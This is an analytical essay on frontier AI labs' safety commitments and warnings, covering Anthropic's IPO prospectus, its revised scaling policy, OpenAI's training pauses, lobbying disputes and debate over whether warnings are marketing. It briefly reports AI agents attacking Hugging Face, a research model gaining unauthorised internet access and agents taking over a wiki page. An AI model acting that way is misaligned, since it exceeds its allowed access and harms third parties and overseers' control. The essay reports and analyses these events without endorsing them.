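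Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The definition also covers progress that Anthropic expects, so the company can meet it before the acceleration happens.

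Crossing this threshold would require Anthropic to have outside experts review its risk reports. The warning is more useful than the passage about existential risk because it concerns a defined event in the near future and the company can be sued if it misled investors.

Contracts may constrain Anthropic more than any of its statements about safety. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, at $895.4 billion, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Sales grew twelvefold in a year, so Anthropic may be able to afford this, but some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. Anthropic could slow its research and keep serving customers for a while, but a slowdown that let competitors take those customers would be much harder to survive.

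### Why the prospectus gives no odds

Under a rule called Item 105, American companies must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky, as Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* explains. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Until 2020 the rule covered only the "most significant" factors, according to the official release on govinfo. In guidance on an older version of the rule, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to list risks in order of importance but noted that the rule didn't explicitly require it. The rule doesn't require companies to say how likely each risk is.

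Lawyers have good reasons to list every risk without estimating how likely each one is. If a company leaves out a risk and its shares then fall because of it, investors may sue. An unnecessary warning adds only a paragraph, while a probability would give investors' lawyers a number to dispute. Courts have also found it misleading for a company to describe something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. This may be why Anthropic disclosed past failures along with future dangers.

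If a catastrophe would make Anthropic's shares worthless, a 1% chance of one means an expected loss of $10 on a $1,000 holding, and a 25% chance means an expected loss of $250. Both risks are large enough to matter to an investor, and Anthropic could use the same sentence to describe either. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from its wording about how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

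The text published by FindLaw also requires companies to explain how each risk affects the business or its shares. Anthropic accordingly wrote that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to make new models safe, and that this could harm its business. Investors can choose not to buy the shares, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

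Many journalists were struck by the length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus. It fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX owns the frontier lab xAI, so the difference suggests that Anthropic chose to disclose more than it had to. But the section's length is a bad measure of danger to humanity, because much of it is about ordinary problems such as losing staff, relying on a few large customers and local opposition to data centres. Mills counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and 15,600 for Meta.

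### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to halt both development and release.

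Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
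2. **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but politicians were more interested in competitiveness and growth.
3. **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The think tank RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every lab prevent even its own chief executive from getting round the rules on using models, and have security good enough to stop hackers working for governments. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and published risk reports. The old policy would have required a pause if a model could automate research before the recommended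 security existed, but the new one lets Anthropic continue as long as it describes the gap in a risk report.

Anthropic's main argument for giving up the promise is that if a careful lab stopped alone, the least careful labs would set the pace. But Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the myth, Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A lab that expects commercial pressure to grow has a similar reason to commit itself in advance.

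The best defence of the change is that Anthropic was honest about it, announcing the change and explaining it. The company says it could instead have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, which critics would have found harder to notice. Still, Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, which shows how easily the company can change it.

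Anthropic has since made new promises that don't depend on its rivals. By November it had started working with the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Amodei calls such measures first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". For now, some of Anthropic's newest promises appear in a signed essay, which is less binding than the policy the company weakened in February.

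Amodei hasn't said who would decide that Anthropic should stop building AI, but the prospectus describes who controls the company. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run it indefinitely, and together with employees they can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to prevent a halt, and nobody outside the company could easily force one.

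### What the companies did

Actions are usually better evidence than promises because they require a company to give something up. Anthropic gave up some of its lead when it delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security, although by the AI Futures Project's estimates, delaying one run by several weeks gains only a few days.

Anthropic faced clearer consequences in February for refusing the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A district court mostly sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in September, as Nolan recounts. Anthropic refused the terms in the same month it dropped its promise to pause. It was willing to lose a very large customer over a principle, though not one about extinction.

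OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

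In the same document, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Pachocki had expressed a personal hope for documented cases of this kind in his September essay, and they became company policy within about two months.

Both pauses followed incidents, so they show that OpenAI can stop expensive work when something goes wrong, but not that it would stop because of a predicted danger. They also did little to change its direction. In mid-August, around the time of the first pause, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, according to Kahn. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

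OpenAI's framework has also proved less restrictive than it once seemed. William Saunders and his colleagues had persuaded the company to promise not to release a system it rated a "Critical" danger. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated critical for cybersecurity. The release didn't necessarily break the promise, which was about the danger left after safeguards, and OpenAI has revised the framework since.

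### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have published much less about their internal debates. Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework within months of Anthropic's first, and its chief executive has suggested that without regulation, no company can slow down alone. Meta's chief executive has mostly written about the benefits of giving everyone a powerful assistant. Neither company has announced a training pause like OpenAI's.

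Part of the difference comes from how the companies are organised. Google and Meta sold shares to the public long before they had frontier models, so they never had to introduce this technology to first-time investors. They must list material risks in their annual reports, but both earn most of their money from advertising. An accident that could ruin Anthropic might be a minor expense for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which might therefore need to write less about that risk in its reports.

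Their silence is therefore weak evidence about what their staff think, and employees of both companies signed the July letter. It is also weak evidence about safety, since a silent lab may have had serious incidents or may have few to disclose. But it does make both companies harder to hold to account. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic for dropping a promise because it published both the promise and its reasons for dropping it.

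### Public positions and lobbying

Companies can ask for regulation in public and oppose particular rules in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, accused OpenAI of this in September. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states.

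The charge is awkward for OpenAI because Pachocki had just called for the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, among others. Both men could be right, since Pachocki was giving his own opinion and may have no say in the company's lobbying. OpenAI might also favour audits in general but object to a bill's details, or prefer one federal system to several state ones. Bores has his own interest in the argument, and Axios' account doesn't include the lobbying documents that would show what OpenAI asked for.

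OpenAI replied instead that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios, "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue." A few days earlier, Kahn reports, evidence had emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it.

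The companies' positions on SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, are easier to compare because they stated them in letters. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. Anthropic, after winning the change that Saunders criticised, said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. All four companies have since spoken more favourably of some kind of government oversight, but none asked for the strictest version of the bill while it could still become law.

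Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without a federal law to replace it. He now wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from negligence lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei's positions here could cost Anthropic money, so they are better evidence of his sincerity than his support for three chip-control bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), which would mainly hold back Chinese competitors.

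Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The Pentagon dispute had already made this a real risk.

Public records don't fully show whether a company lobbies for what it says it wants. Federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but they don't have to state which side it took. Companies can also lobby through trade associations, which may oppose a rule that one of their members supports. The best evidence would be the amendments that lobbyists proposed, but legislators don't have to publish them.

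### Internal disagreement in official documents

Official documents usually present a company as having a single opinion, and few record disagreement among staff. Anthropic's 2025 study of its employees is a partial exception, but it was about how AI was changing their work. When Anthropic explained its new policy in February, it wrote of "internal uncertainty" about whether models had crossed its thresholds, but it didn't say whether staff disagreed with each other or were all unsure.

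In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage human work. It judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and also released two reviews of the report, one by its own staff and one by the independent evaluator METR. Readers could compare the company's conclusion with the opinions of people who had been asked to find faults in it. Publishing both reviews was more informative than publishing only the internal one, because internal reviewers work for the company.

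Anthropic's current policy requires outside reviewers to be candid and disinterested in some circumstances. These reviewers can reveal disagreement between Anthropic and other experts, but not necessarily disagreement among its employees. A company could reveal internal disagreement by letting staff attach a dissent to a risk report, as judges do with court decisions. It could also publish the range of estimates from an anonymous poll of the people who worked on the report.

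The prospectus is the most binding document in which a frontier lab has acknowledged worry among its own people. Hubinger and others had already made their fears public, so leaving them out might have misled investors. But the words "within our organization" were enough to cover them, and would be accurate whether few or many employees feared a catastrophe.

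## Whether the warnings are marketing, and how they are received

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company still carried out the largest initial public offering in history in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A sceptic might conclude that such warnings are good for business. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) calls AI companies "flawed messengers" because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and seeking favourable rules. He still takes the warnings seriously, and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

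Some critics think the warnings advertise the power of AI, and some think companies use them to win rules that burden rivals. Others believe the warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Still others believe that lab staff mean what they say but live in a closed culture. Evidence against one of these suspicions may not weaken the others.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Labs warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, and critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Karpf takes a milder view of Dario Amodei. He considers Amodei's concern genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, and wrote in September that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

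Extinction is an unusual risk for investors because it would destroy all their other investments too. Suppose a warning convinces an investor, who is choosing between shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket chain, that there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone. Both holdings would be worthless in that case, so only the other 90% of futures matter to the choice. If the warning also convinces the investor that AI will take over much of the economy, Anthropic becomes the better buy. Warnings about ordinary accidents are much worse for the share price, because a lawsuit or a ban would hurt Anthropic but not the supermarket chain.

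Some of the warnings began before the companies had anything to sell, which suggests they were not only advertising. Sam Altman wrote about the danger before OpenAI existed, and Ilya Sutskever raised it in private years before the company had a product. Early warnings could still attract donors such as Elon Musk, however, and fear can easily coexist with commercial enthusiasm. In June 2015 Altman predicted, in what sounds like a joke, that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first.

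Most leaders of other large technology companies have played down the danger of extinction from AI, though one would expect them to warn about it too if doing so helped to sell AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the labs, said he had never worried about the technology. Fear is therefore not the industry's standard sales pitch. Warnings could still help a young company stand out, while established companies have more to lose from alarmed regulators.

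The timing of warnings is harder to interpret. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published a report on self-improving AI on 4 June, days after filing confidentially for its share sale. According to Fudan, the report called on the major labs to slow down or pause. But Altman wrote less about extinction in the years when OpenAI raised the most money, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were advertising.

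Warnings are also likely to coincide with fundraising when a company raises money often. If it reaches a financial milestone every six months, and a sceptic counts any warning within six weeks on either side, the suspicious periods cover 12 of every 26 weeks. Nearly half of all warnings would fall in those periods even if the company ignored its finances when choosing dates. A proper test would compare how often a lab warns inside and outside such periods, and would allow for events such as the attack on Hugging Face.

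Some people, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, were willing to lose equity when they left and spoke out. The theory that the warnings are marketing doesn't explain their behaviour well. But their sacrifices are weak evidence about the motives of executives who stayed and became richer.

Coxon's warning also caused trouble for the company it was supposedly advertising. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, demanded a halt to Anthropic's share sale pending an investigation of Coxon's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Axios described labs in "full panic" about public hostility to AI, and it is hard to believe they had planned this.

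### Warnings as a way to burden rivals

Sacks had accused Anthropic of a different motive a year earlier. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

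Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal the following week. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it. That investment gave him a reason to favour Anthropic, and Sacks had a professional reason to favour start-ups.

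Rules can favour big companies even if nobody intends them to. A safety law that cost $20 million a year to comply with would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which is roughly $69 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting smaller companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed before Sacks's attack, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Most of the burden therefore falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so the law is poorly suited to keeping start-ups out of the market.

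Karpf complains more specifically that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, and wants outside evaluators to work inside every lab. Karpf doubts that these evaluators would be independent. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs at the lab if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, and that they will depend on the people they are supposed to check if the lab's backers pay them as much as its own staff. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

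Karpf's argument about pay is strong, but it weakens his other point, because evaluators who can't restrain a lab would give Anthropic good publicity without burdening its rivals much. Karpf also writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, though Amodei had asked in June for a law that would let the government block dangerous models.

A company engaged in regulatory capture would probably support rules that hurt its rivals and resist those that hurt itself. Anthropic's record is mixed. It helped narrow SB 1047, but Amodei opposes using a federal AI law to shield companies from negligence lawsuits, a position that leaves Anthropic as open to being sued as other AI companies.

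### Warnings as a distraction

Other critics focus more on the problems that extinction warnings overshadow than on why companies issue them. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues with whom they had written a well-known paper on language models criticised the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. They argued that imagined catastrophes draw attention away from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

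Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines about different dangers or benefits of AI. The headlines about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

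This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but not against all of it, because a voter can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can pass two bills. To find out whether discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects in politics, researchers would have to track hearings, bills and enforcement budgets over several years.

### Sincere people in a closed culture

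Some critics accept that the staff mean every word, and find that more disturbing than marketing would be. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport took the replies from Anthropic's safety researchers literally. As he read them, employees of an American company were saying that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and couldn't be sure of keeping it under control. He asked why they carried on.

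Newport thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use agents without serious trouble. The risky ones have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few checks on their actions, and days to work unsupervised. Newport argues that the labs could stop developing these and lose almost no revenue. Since they don't stop, he suspects they are driven by an ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

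Labs also have more practical reasons. Companies test agents with hacking tools partly to learn what malicious users could do with their models. Long-running agents are also central to automating AI research, which OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a lab must do to stay at the frontier. Newport wrote that the staff had declared no interest in stopping, but Samuel Marks, one of the people he quoted, had blamed competition and said that many of the staff wanted to slow down.

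Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, so, unlike someone who finds the idea plausible, he needs a special explanation of why lab staff think they can. The fear is also common outside the labs, which suggests that lab culture isn't its only source. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and most of them didn't work at frontier labs.

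Support for Coxon's warning from prominent people is weaker evidence, because many of them belong to the same circles. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, told the BBC that 10% seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety at a US government centre for AI standards, wrote that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and was about to join the board of its nonprofit foundation.

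Culture may affect how people respond to the danger more than whether they see it. Outsiders who accept that the risk is 10% don't usually conclude that they should build the technology themselves.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

| Observation | Could sincere worry explain it? | Could self-interest explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warned of danger shortly before selling shares | Yes, because its models were advancing quickly | Yes, because the warnings brought publicity |
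| It asks for tests that it already carries out | Yes, because it would choose tests it believes in | Yes, because its rivals would face new costs |
| Lab leaders call for a slowdown and keep building | Yes, if they think rivals would continue | Yes, because they keep their revenue |
| Altman warned of extinction before founding OpenAI | Yes | Only weakly |
| Altman wrote less about extinction as OpenAI grew | Partly, if he became less worried | Yes, if the subject put investors off |
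| Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up equity | Yes | Only if they valued attention more than money |

The first three observations attract the most attention, but they barely help to distinguish the two explanations.

A sincere belief can be useful to the person who holds it. A doctor who opens a vaccination clinic because she thinks vaccines save lives earns money when she recommends them. Similarly, founders who are afraid of AI can recruit talented people who share their fear and appeal to customers who want a careful supplier. If many start-ups begin with sincere but different beliefs, the ones whose beliefs help them recruit and sell are more likely to survive. The industry can therefore end up with leaders whose convictions are good for business, even if nobody lies.

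Self-interest probably has more influence on what sincere people emphasise. An executive who fears extinction may still prefer the remedies that cost the company least, and may not notice the preference.

### The reaction in Washington

Politicians responded to Coxon and his colleagues within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been one of the loudest supporters of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg.

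Many American responses supported existing plans. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, organised a briefing for senators and promised legislation to pause development. Cruz's remarks are better evidence that the warning changed somebody's position, or at least what he was willing to say. None of these statements committed anyone to vote for a particular law.

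The Defense Department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning. At a conference that week he said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with government could limit the harm. The department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, and Michael told reporters it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. In the remarks The Next Web quotes, he didn't explain why he thought Evan Hubinger's estimate was wrong.

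In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, the day of Coxon's thread, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (quoted in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). There is no sign that he was replying to Coxon.

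Two weeks later Bessent addressed the warnings directly, saying that the government wouldn't give the labs a "liability shield" and that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October he complained of "alarmism without solutions" and repeated that the United States could not lose its lead (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Amodei had already proposed a three-part plan in September, though Bessent may have thought it left too much to the government.

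Bessent's advice to the labs conflicts with his view of China. If every American lab slowed down, the lead he wants to protect would shrink. If only one did, the others would overtake it, which is why the labs had asked for government help. His one concession to shared danger was a plan to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. But President Trump, who has called predictions of AI doom a hoax, had said the week before that he didn't want a safety agreement with China.

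Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. He said his personal estimate was greater than 10%. Pringle reported it as a maximum of 10%, and Bessent attributed it to the labs themselves.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, was also behind this one. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says CAIS "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks write in the CAIS newsletter that CAIS led the effort. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

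CAIS made three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises:

1. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
2. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February.
3. It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The prospectus supports the first charge, and Anthropic's own policy documents support the second. However, Anthropic announced the February change and published its reasons, though the statement says it weakened its pledges "quietly". The third charge is almost the reverse of Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was encouraging too much regulation. Both could be true if the company wanted stricter rules for others than for itself.

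The signers include Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Gary Marcus signed although he had said in September that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Thomas Dietterich also signed, although he had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he objected to its assumptions. They could all sign because the statement reports Anthropic's warnings without endorsing them, so even a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can object to a company building something it says is dangerous.

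Some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement doesn't compare Anthropic's safety with its competitors'. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, had called it by far the more responsible of his two employers. A company can be the most careful in its industry and still be unsafe, so his judgement doesn't refute the statement. But it complicates the question of what investors, customers or staff should do, since many who left Anthropic would move to a less careful lab.

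### What is known about audiences

Coxon's first post had reached 159 million views by 10 September, according to Newton. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post, which made a similar complaint about OpenAI, had reached 6.1 million. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, doesn't think Coxon planned for the post to spread so widely. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the attack on Hugging Face and AI's new results in mathematics had dried out by September. He says fear spread because it is "the simplest story".

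Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had also made the audience more receptive. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so 159 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Leike. The views also don't show that anyone believed him, since people look at posts they find ridiculous too.

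The data-centre polls didn't ask about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the messages about AI but not who delivered them. These results therefore don't show whether the same warning is more persuasive from a lab employee than from a professor.

An experiment could settle this. Four randomly chosen groups would read the same warning, attributed to a current employee, a former employee who gave up shares, a chief executive or a professor, and a fifth group would read no warning. The study would need roughly 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 in all, to detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups from a baseline of about 50%. The researchers should ask about trust in the company as well as fear of AI and support for regulation. If a warning from the company's own staff made people more afraid of AI but also more willing to trust the company, that would show that even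 a sincere warning can work as an advertisement.
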